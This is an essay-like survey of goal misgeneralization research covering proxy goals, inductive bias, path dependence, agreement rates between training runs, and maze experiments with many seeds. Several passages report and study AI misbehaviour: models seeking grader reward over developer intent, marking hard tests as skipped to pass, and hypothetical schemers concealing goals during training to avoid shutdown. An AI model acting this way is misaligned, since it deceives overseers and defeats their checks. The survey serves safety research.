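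However, the networks would have to share more than a general picture of the world. Experiments with artificial data by Gerasimov and colleagues raised the possibility that two networks cover the same region of meaning but divide it into different concepts. A basic concept in one network would then be a combination of concepts in the other, so a goal built on it would be simpler for the first network than for the second. Even networks with identical lists of concepts could differ in which goals are simple for them, because it is probably easier for a network to build a goal on a concept it represents strongly and uses often than on one it represents only faintly.

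### The training signal as a goal

The goal "do whatever gets rewarded" passes the reward filter in every environment. An agent with this goal can copy any behaviour that earns reward, including that of an agent with the intended goal. It will never score lower than that agent, as long as it can work out what earns reward and doing so takes little effort. Designers could move the coin away from the end wall, but no similar change to training would separate this goal from the intended one. If they add a training situation in which only the right behaviour earns reward, an agent that seeks reward will learn the right behaviour there too.

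Only the expressibility filter can rule out reward itself as a candidate proxy. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent had a concept of its own reward, since it received only an image of the game. A language model that has read about how developers train language models is much more likely to have such a concept.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* works through a case of this kind. An AI system learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. It could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both policies earn full reward, so training may produce either. They come apart later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper also proves that if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system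 can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally in all situations predicts the engineer. The reward filter then removes the *intended* goal, because reporting the truth costs reward. (This second case involves faulty feedback, so it is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.)

Kokotajlo gives an argument that training will push capable systems towards this goal. If a system is trying to do anything other than get rewarded, there will be occasions when this reduces its reward, and each time training will adjust it to care more about reward. His essay also lists several objections. Such occasions may never arise in training, or may be too rare to have much effect. Something easier to learn may track reward perfectly, as moving right did in CoinRun. And although the brain's reward system shapes what people want, few people make its activity their main aim in life.

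An experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the objections. They studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training it often had an expert partner, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent's inputs included the reward it had just received, but it kept following its partner through repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

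Recent evidence from a language model points the other way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these texts implied that graders reward a compact way of writing lists in Python code, while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy used the compact style minus how often the second did. It is positive if the model tends to follow the grader's supposed preference, negative if it tends to follow the developer's, and close to zero if neither belief has more influence than the other.

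The researchers applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed closer to zero, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone. The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty far more in a late version than in an early one.

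This is quite strong evidence that the concept "what the grader rewards" can drive behaviour, because when the researchers changed the belief, the behaviour changed too. They also checked the method on a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit faulty rewards, and found a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the results for o3 come from a single training run, so they can't show whether separate runs would all move towards the grader. The test also doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

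Even "do whatever gets rewarded" can describe more than one goal. Kokotajlo distinguishes the goal of receiving reinforcement from the goal of acting in ways that would earn reinforcement if training were still going on. These goals lead to different behaviour once training has ended, or if the system becomes able to edit the code that scores it.

#### Goals that pass by concealment

A system that understands its situation well could make the reward filter almost useless. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal but behaves exactly as its developers want throughout training, because it knows they may shut it down if it behaves badly. Kokotajlo raises the possibility that pretty much any goal would lead a system to perform well in training, since good performance helps it pursue that goal later. Nearly all of the 10,000 single-concept goals in the counting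 example would then pass, instead of ten.

That is probably too pessimistic. A system that cares only about finishing its current conversation gains nothing by protecting its future. A system must also have acquired a goal before it can behave well for the sake of that goal, so goals that never arise early in training would not benefit. But very many goals could still give a system a reason to behave well in training, and the reward filter can do little to narrow them. If capable systems behave well for this reason, any short list of candidate goals must come from the inductive biases of training.

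### A published list of candidates

Kokotajlo lists six hypotheses about the goals a future language model might have, and two ways of mixing them. The list first appeared in a forum post, *What goals will AIs have?*, and concerns "Agent-3", a fictional system that can do the work of a human research engineer. Its developers trained it mainly through automated scoring on a wide range of tasks. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely every entry was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The estimates add up to more than 100% because several entries can be prominent at once.

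| Candidate goal | The three estimates | What a network needs to express it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the developers' written specification | 25%, 5%, 40% | A concept of the document and what it requires |
| Do what the developers intended | 15%, 30%, 40% | A concept of human intentions |
| Follow a distorted version of either | 70%, 40%, 50% | Depends on the distortion |
| Get reward or reinforcement | 50%, 5%, 20% | A concept of the grading process |
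| Pursue other proxies, or widely useful things such as knowledge, power and resources | 50%, 80%, 50% | Anything from a score counter to a concept of power |
| Something else | 50%, 90%, 50% | Unknown |
| Pursue one goal in some situations and another elsewhere | 80%, 90%, 80% | The concepts in both goals, and a condition |
| Balance several goals against each other | 40%, 90%, 80% | The concepts in all the goals, and their relative importance |

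Three of these entries rely on shared concepts. Any capable language model is likely to represent the written specification, the developers' intentions and the grading process, because people write about them and they matter in training. But in each case, the concept alone does not determine the behaviour. Two models could both have the goal of following their specification and behave quite differently because their developers wrote different documents.

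Knowledge, power and resources are on the list for a different reason. They are useful in a wide range of environments, so an agent that seeks them will often earn more reward. A network still needs the concept of a resource to pursue resources as such, but these candidates are common because of how the tasks are structured.

The other entries are categories with no obvious limit on their size. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a liking for rising numbers. A model trained partly on video games might learn to make scores go up, and would then be somewhat distracted at work if someone added a score counter to its messaging software. This proxy depends on the model's training history, and another model with the same concepts but no video games in its training would have no special reason to learn it. A distorted version of a specification could be almost anything, since there are many ways to misread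 a long document.

The list is short mainly because its entries are broad. All three forecasters gave at least 80% to goals that switch with the situation, which have the same form as the pairs in the counting example. They disagreed widely about the simpler entries, with estimates for reward ranging from 5% to 50%. These are personal guesses about a fictional system, and Kokotajlo describes himself and his colleagues as extremely uncertain. But if what people already know about language models' concepts implied a small set of candidates, their estimates would probably be closer together.

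### Goals that match no concept

Both filters assume that a proxy consists of concepts. A network might instead respond to a raw feature of its input, or have a collection of habits that each work in one kind of situation. "Keep moving right" in CoinRun may be such a habit, and one game-playing agent's apparent goal turned out to be a colour channel in its input image. If proxies can be made of such things, there are many candidates that no list of concepts would include.

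Large models can have narrow habits too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as "x + y − 3" by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When the expression was "6 + 2", the model asked the user what 6 was before giving the answer, although the instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values. This looks more like a habit picked up from the form of the examples than a goal of asking at least one question. Gopher learned it from the prompt, with no change to its parameters, so the case is only an analogy for training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may likewise learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip", which lets it pass without doing the work, and that it need not reason about reward to learn this.

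The usual reply is that habits stop working as tasks become more varied, so more capable systems have to rely on a model of the world. A proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, cited in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, supports this reply. It shows that an agent that performs well under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. An agent that runs to the right out of habit would fail if someone moved the coin, so it would not count as capable in this sense.

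But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show whether that goal is made of the same concepts as the agent's knowledge. A model, like a programmer, can understand software testing perfectly well and still skip the difficult tests. The proof also requires the agent to succeed under *every* change, which no real system achieves.

The experiments give the reply some support. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took agents trained on the intended goal and scored them on the proxy, using levels where the two conflict. The results suggest that agents that did badly on the intended goal could still pursue the proxy competently. Agents with only brittle habits would more likely have failed at the proxy too. However, an agent with a robust habit that happens to lead to the same place would earn the same score.

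Changing a system's beliefs is a better test. A model that skips tests purely out of habit should keep skipping them whatever it comes to believe about its grader, but if it skips them because it expects the grader to reward this, its behavior should change when that belief does. In the o3 run, the model's choices followed its beliefs about the grader more closely in the later stages of training, as the reply predicts, at least for this one concept.

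## What decides which candidate training selects, and how often would two runs agree?

Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into two classes. In the training pictures, the first class is always a blue shape of one form and the second is always a red shape of another, so the network could sort perfectly by either colour or form. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) and reports that networks tested with the colours swapped always turn out to have learned the colour rule. The training data didn't favour either rule, so the preference for colour came from inductive bias.

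If goals behaved like this, separate runs would learn the same proxy however many candidates there were. Nobody can yet calculate how training ranks goals, and *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta et al., 2025) still describes the inductive biases of neural networks as poorly understood. But there are several plausible mechanisms, and they would lead to quite different rates of agreement between runs.

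### Simple goals take up more room

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Imagine writing them all out as one string of N bits. For the network to pursue a particular goal, some of those bits must have particular values, and the rest can be anything. If the goal fixes b bits, its share of all possible settings is

2^(N − b) / 2^N = 2^(−b)

A goal that fixes 10 bits takes up 1/1,024 of the space, and one that fixes 13 takes up 1/8,192. If training amounted to a random choice among the settings that fit the data, it would find the first goal eight times as often as the second. This is why each goal gets a weight of 2 to the minus b, as in the earlier example with 10,000 concepts.

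The cost b depends on what the network already contains. Hubinger pictures a network as a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective, though he doubts that real networks divide so neatly. Capable networks would all need much the same world model and planning procedure, so the cost of a goal depends on the objective.

Hubinger cites work by Mingard and others that tested whether training resembles a random choice among solutions that fit the data. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Mingard and others compared how often it reaches a particular solution with how often that solution appears among randomly drawn parameters that fit the data. The two probabilities were similar, which suggests that the share of parameter space a solution occupies largely explains why training finds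 it more or less often than others. But these networks learned from a fixed set of data. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data as it acts, so early events have more opportunity to affect what it learns later.

Simplicity may also compete with other biases. Hubinger considers speed, a bias towards networks that need little computation for each decision. A system that conceals its goal during training can have a very simple objective, because almost any long-term goal will do. However, it needs extra computation to work out what its designers want before it can imitate a system that wants the same thing. A simplicity bias therefore favours such a system while a speed bias counts against it, so its ranking depends on their relative strength.

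*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) raises a more basic objection to talk of simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. Belrose and Pope prefer to rely on biases that researchers have observed or derived for real networks, such as a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. That bias might explain "keep moving right" in CoinRun, since an agent that follows this rule does much the same thing whatever is on the screen.

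### What the network learns first

Gradient descent improves the network it has rather than comparing finished networks and choosing the simplest, so whichever feature becomes useful first has an advantage.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a network predicts reward by adding up two signals, one for the end wall and one for the coin. In training the two always appear together, but the wall is larger on the screen and its signal is three times as strong. When both are present, the prediction is

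3w + c

where w and c are weights that start at zero, and the correct answer is 1. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error times the strength of its signal, so w grows three times as fast as c. When w reaches 0.3 and c reaches 0.1, the prediction is exactly 1, the error is zero, and learning stops. The wall now contributes 0.9 of the prediction and the coin 0.1, although both were perfectly reliable guides to the reward.

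The imbalance is usually greater in a network with several layers, because a signal passes through a series of weights and each weight changes faster when the others are large. A signal with an early lead therefore tends to extend it.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe how a feature that a network learns early can "screen off" the need for another that would do the same job. This may help explain why moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made such a difference. On those levels the wall signal gives the wrong prediction, so the error returns, and the network can reduce it by relying more on the coin. An agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward on average, but the few levels where it fails still push its parameters in a consistent direction.

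The order of learning depends on details that a shared ontology doesn't determine. If another developer drew the coin three times as prominently as the wall, the same calculation would give the coin 0.9 of the prediction. Both networks would have both signals but would rank them in opposite orders.

### When early accidents last

Chance can also decide what a network learns first. Hebbar and Hubinger define *path dependence* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. In his talk, Hubinger contrasts high path dependence, where runs that differ in small ways can end in very different models, with low path dependence, where similar training processes arrive at essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on.

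For example, an early wall detector might make it easier to learn to run to the end of the level, while an early coin detector makes it easier to learn to fetch the coin. Once an agent earns full reward with either skill, training does little to teach it the other, so whichever detector happened to develop first would determine the final goal. But Hebbar and Hubinger also describe a case in which training looks path-dependent until a more powerful mechanism develops late and replaces both earlier ones. The order in which the detectors developed would then not affect the final goal.

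*Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a hypothetical example from reinforcement learning. A language model produces ten answers, of which two are correct, and both happen to use British spelling. Training makes answers like those two more likely, so the next batch contains more British spelling, including in its correct answers.

A simple model of this process is an urn with one British and one American ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same kind, and repeats this many times. The share of British balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the first few draws influence that value most. Nothing corrects an early imbalance because neither kind of ball is better. Proxies that earn the same reward are in a similar position, although real training also has inductive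 biases that may favour one of them.

In his talk, Hubinger gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. Supporting high path dependence, copies of the language model BERT that had identical further training data sometimes generalised very differently, and reinforcement learning often gives different results with different seeds. His evidence for low path dependence is "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic seems for a long time to learn nothing general and then settles on an exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought that either view, or one of many positions in between, could well be right. He wrote this in 2022, and his examples come from networks much smaller than today's.

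*Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks, including arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. If its title is a fair summary, the networks learned the same features either way but encoded them differently. Networks could then converge on the same concepts while path dependence still affects how they use them.

Path dependence matters most for a system that conceals its goal. Hubinger argues that once a system behaves well in training for the sake of some later aim, every such aim earns the same reward, so training does little to change the aim. The system keeps whatever proxy it had picked up by then. That proxy could differ from run to run if path dependence is high, but if it is low, each run should end with the same concealed goal, the simplest long-term one available.

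### How often two runs agree

Let pᵢ be the probability that a training procedure selects candidate i when the seed is random. Two independent runs both select candidate i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. The agreement rate, which is the probability that they select the same proxy, is therefore

Σᵢ pᵢ²

With K candidates, one can also write this as

Σᵢ pᵢ² = 1/K + Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/K)²

The last term can't be negative, so the agreement rate is at least 1/K. The rate exceeds 1/K only when training is more likely to select some candidates than others.

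| Number of candidates | Probabilities | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 0.50 |
| 10 | Equal | 0.10 |
| 10 | One at 0.9, the others share 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | One at 0.9, the others share 0.1 | 0.81 |

Two runs agree more often with a long list that has a clear favourite than with two equal candidates, but the favourite needs a considerable lead. If the ranking comes from simplicity, a candidate that is 3 bits simpler than each of nine equal rivals has eight times the weight of any one of them. The rivals' combined weight is still larger than the favourite's, so training selects the favourite only 47% of the time, and two runs agree 25% of the time. To be selected 90% of the time, it would have to be about 6.3 bits simpler than each rival.

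Low path dependence doesn't guarantee agreement either. Hubinger describes it as training that always finds the simplest solution, which would make the agreement rate 1. Random sampling, as in Mingard's comparison, would select the simplest solution most often, but not always. If there were only two candidate goals and they took up equal volumes of parameter space, two runs would agree only half the time, even if the course of training had no effect on the outcome.

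Treating candidates i and j as the same goal raises the agreement rate by 2pᵢpⱼ. If half of all CoinRun agents learned "keep moving right" and half learned "go to the last wall", their agreement rate would be 0.5, but a test that only moved the coin would measure it as 1.

The probability that n runs all select the same proxy is Σᵢ pᵢⁿ, where pᵢ is the probability that a run selects proxy i. This matters for the safeguard that Shah and colleagues discuss, in which several models defer to a human when they disagree. If one unintended goal has a probability of 0.9, three models will all share it 73% of the time. If there are ten equally likely candidates, three models will all share a goal 1% of the time.

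### Different developers

All of these figures assume that the runs use the same procedure. Suppose a second developer's procedure selects candidate i with probability qᵢ. The agreement rate between one system from each developer is

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

Suppose two developers have the same two candidate proxy goals. The first developer's training selects them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second's with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Two runs by the same developer agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Two runs by different developers agree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

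The rate of agreement between two developers' systems can even be zero. If one procedure always produces agents that seek the coin and the other always produces agents that seek the wall, both developers will find their own results perfectly reproducible, but their systems will never agree. The rate between developers can't exceed the square root of the product of their own agreement rates. Sharing a set of K candidates guarantees an agreement rate of at least 1/K between runs of one procedure, but it doesn't guarantee any agreement between different developers' systems.

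How much developers' rankings of the candidates differ is an empirical question, since developers may use different architectures, initial weights, data and rewards, and any of these could change the order. Hebbar and Hubinger treat variation between seeds separately from sensitivity to small changes in the training setup. They suggest that if path dependence is high, laboratories might have to copy a training procedure very exactly to reproduce its effects on alignment. A careless copy might also make the system less capable, which would at least warn the laboratory.

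### The dispute over counting

The number of candidates doesn't determine their probabilities, so arguments from number to probability need care. The best-known example concerns *schemers*, systems that pretend to share their designers' aims so that they can gain power and pursue their own. In a report on schemers, Joe Carlsmith sets out a "counting argument" that training should be expected to produce one, other things being equal. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so in this sense there are more possible schemers.

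Hubinger makes a similar argument with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell, and could otherwise care about anything. There is only one way to be Jesus, but there are several ways to be Luther and a huge number of ways to be Pascal.

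Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and a network that learns to add them has 19,999 possible answers to each. If it trains on 992 of these problems, the number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^99,999,008

which has more than 430 million digits. Virtually all of these functions give wrong answers to the remaining problems. By the logic of the counting argument, training should almost always produce a network that has memorised its examples and can't add anything else. In fact, networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

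Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and others rewarded networks for mistakes on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data. Some had parameters quite close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training doesn't end at such networks, although it could.

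According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle has no correct value until one specifies how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if one chooses the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

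Defenders of counting arguments, including Hubinger, accept that counting functions gives absurd results, and reply that one should instead count the parameter settings that implement each function. Memorising examples of addition takes many parameters, while learning a general rule leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings implement the rule. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it might still favour schemers if a schemer's simple goal also leaves more parameters free.

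I think this reply succeeds against the parody, but it changes the argument.

Once each goal is weighted by its simplicity, the outcome depends much more on the weights than on the number of goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay illustrates this with a lottery. Most tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose, but this follows only because every ticket has the same chance. Nobody has shown that goals have equal chances, and Hubinger himself says the biases that would set their weights are poorly understood.

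Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more convincing: there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless there is some reason training would not produce one. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would once have made memorisation look likely. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

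The evidence about memorisation doesn't justify such a low figure. It shows that networks do well on new examples that resemble their training data. This rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether a network learned the intended goal or a proxy, since the CoinRun agent also did well on such examples and a schemer would too.

Arguing from a short list of proxies has the same weakness as arguing from a long list of schemers. Having only three candidates doesn't imply that each has a probability of one third, or that one of them will dominate. Even the minimum agreement rate of 1/K depends on how the candidates are listed. Dividing "go to the end of the level" into "go to the last wall" and "go as far right as possible" turns two candidates into three and lowers the minimum from 1/2 to 1/3, without any change to the networks.

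The argument depends on how likely a particular training procedure is to select each candidate. Researchers can estimate how often two runs agree directly, without a complete list of candidates, by training many agents with different seeds and measuring the share of pairs that learn the same proxy. If seven of ten agents run to the wall and three fetch the coin, 24 of the 45 pairs match, for an estimated agreement rate of 0.53. The estimate is rough with so few agents, and it applies only to that procedure and to the differences that the test can detect.

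## Do game-playing agents trained the same way learn the same proxy?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the CoinRun paper, describes an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line appeared in a random place each time, so its position couldn't serve as a proxy. The researchers then put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving aside cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The researchers report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

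"Reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" earned the same reward in training, and every run seemed to learn the second. This suggests that separate runs learn the same proxy, but the test used only one pair of objects, and other pairs might reveal differences between the runs.

### A hundred agents at a time

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in the original maze. The game shrinks its picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. So the agent may not have been able to see the line in many of the mazes where it seemed to prefer the gem.

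They built a simpler version with a fixed 5 × 5 grid, pure colours, and no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new mazes.

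Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how often an agent reached each object first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and a randomly moving agent needed 96, so the number of steps helps distinguish an agent with a different goal from an unskilled one. Even an agent that pursues only one object will sometimes step on the other along the way. To measure how often this happens, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

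When 100 agents trained on the yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference, although they were just as competent. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain the change, because the green line, like the red one, matches the yellow line only in shape.

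### A colour channel in place of a concept

The explanation lies in how computers store images. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so the agent's input contains no separate signal for yellow. A network can find a yellow line by looking for brightness in the red channel alone or in the green channel alone, and either will do in training. On a black background, an agent that relied on just one channel would see the following:

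| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent that relies on the green channel will therefore choose the gem when the alternative is a red line, because it can't see the line. If the alternative is a green line, the line looks exactly as it did in training and the gem's shape is unfamiliar, so the agent should prefer the line. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite in both cases. On this account, much of the apparent preference for yellow came from agents that could not detect the other object.

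The textured backgrounds were not equally bright in the three channels, which could have made one channel more useful than another. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Choices between the gem and a red line now looked much more like choices between the gem and a green line than before. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

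If the channel explains the preference for the gem, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They did, and differences in the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). That is a substantial share, but the researchers had expected a closer fit.

Another of their experiments fits the explanation badly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line, and then had them choose between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal, so nearly every agent should have chosen it, but about half pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this. In other tests the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls, and the green in the yellow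 line might have led some of them to avoid it too.

Even so, the black-background experiment comes close to a direct test of the argument about proxies. The agents had the same network design and the same kind of training, and every run had access to the same few obvious ways to recognise the line: the red channel, the green channel, the shape, or some mixture. Which one an agent learned still depended on the seed. If the agents had divided evenly into two groups, each with its own proxy, two agents picked at random would have shared a proxy only half the time.

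The result also shows that a person could easily draw up the wrong list. Someone thinking in human concepts would have listed "yellow things" and "lines" and missed the distinction between red and green that separated the agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn more meaningful concepts, and that objects in real images rarely have such pure colours. A more varied environment might have forced the agents to combine the channels into something closer to yellow.

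Two parts of a single agent can also learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the actor kept moving right while the critic valued the end wall. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to the parts' different inductive biases. They point out that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if its critic learned to value the right one, so a researcher who found the intended goal in the critic could not assume that the agent would pursue it.

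### Underspecification and rare agents

Machine learning researchers had already seen the same problem outside games. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's summary, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed in several fields that retraining a model with a new random seed can change how it handles unfamiliar data without changing its test score. An ordinary test uses data like the training data, so it can't distinguish between solutions that fit those data equally well.

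Some solutions are also very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, then tested each on 11 pairs of objects. White is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can recognise the line in more ways. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they showed no preference between a yellow line and the white one they had trained on.

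Testing hundreds of agents on many measures will produce some extreme values by chance, and the researchers dismiss one oddity as almost certainly a statistical accident. But with 1,000 mazes per test, chance would typically shift a measured preference by less than two percentage points, so it can't explain a strong preference. It is harder to say whether each unusual agent has a distinct goal.

A rare proxy barely changes the agreement rate. If one run in 500 learns a different proxy and all the others learn the same one, two randomly chosen runs agree 99.6% of the time. Testing ten agents would give a 2% chance of finding one with the different proxy, and testing 100 would give an 18% chance. A careful study of one agent can therefore identify the usual proxy without revealing that exceptions exist.

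### When one feature has a clear lead

In Brown and Young's mazes of coloured shapes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the original result. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed much less preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence of all.

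Each of these agents had its own training sequence and only one seed, so the study doesn't measure agreement between repeated runs. It does give some idea of how much the seed affected their choices, because Brown and Young built a formula that predicts an agent's choices from its training sequence alone. The formula gives each colour and shape a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features, faster for noticeable features than for faint ones, until the object as a whole is valuable enough. The formula's 57 adjustable settings are the same for all 298 agents.

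The average prediction error was 0.368 for a guess that treats every outcome as equally likely, and 0.151 for the formula. Fitting the values of colours and shapes separately to each agent's actual choices lowered it only to 0.125. The training sequence alone thus provided

(0.368 − 0.151) / (0.368 − 0.125) ≈ 0.89

or about 89% of the improvement available from knowing how much each agent valued each feature. The seed and the formula's own faults share the remaining 11%. This calculation ignores any special liking for a particular combination, such as red crosses, so it may understate the seed's influence.

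Agents also kept some of what they had learned from earlier goals. One trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue things and diamonds afterwards. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second. For example, an agent that had learned to reach a red diamond could reach a red cross partly by pursuing red, and it ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent trained on the cross alone. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences considerably. But a version of the formula that ignored order did almost as well across all the agents, with an error of 0.153, so order mattered less overall than these cases suggest.

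The two maze studies may have had different results because the random seed matters most when candidate proxies are closely matched. Red and green brightness are almost interchangeable ways to find a yellow line on a black background, so small random differences in training can determine which one an agent learns. Training seems to have favoured a cross over the colour red strongly enough to make the outcome predictable. The studies also used different networks and mazes, so testing this explanation would require many seeds for each of Brown and Young's training sequences.

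### Do larger models and richer data make runs agree?

Brown and Young's networks have 4.8 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Training a large model hundreds of times would be extremely expensive, but *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled a smaller set of 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

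Models of the same size usually got similar scores on multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Some of that agreement comes from questions that both models answer correctly, so it is little evidence of whether they make the same mistakes.

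Simple classifiers could extract information about grammar and meaning about equally well from models with different seeds, so the models held similar information but still gave different answers. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and lower final scores. Their parameter statistics became unusual long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. These outliers differed in skill, and an unusual goal might not show up in training error, scores or parameter statistics.

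Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined five seeds at each size from the same collection. They compared the probabilities p and p′ that two models gave to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p × log(p / p′)

The sum is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The untrained models made similar predictions because they treated every token as almost equally likely. Their predictions became more similar as they learned which words are common, then diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context. All of them kept getting better at predicting text during that time, so they were improving in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart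 as they had begun.

The later convergence was uneven. Models came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", but remained much further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended up further apart than they were before training. If this holds for much larger models, overall similarity could hide disagreement about the less common things that a goal might concern.

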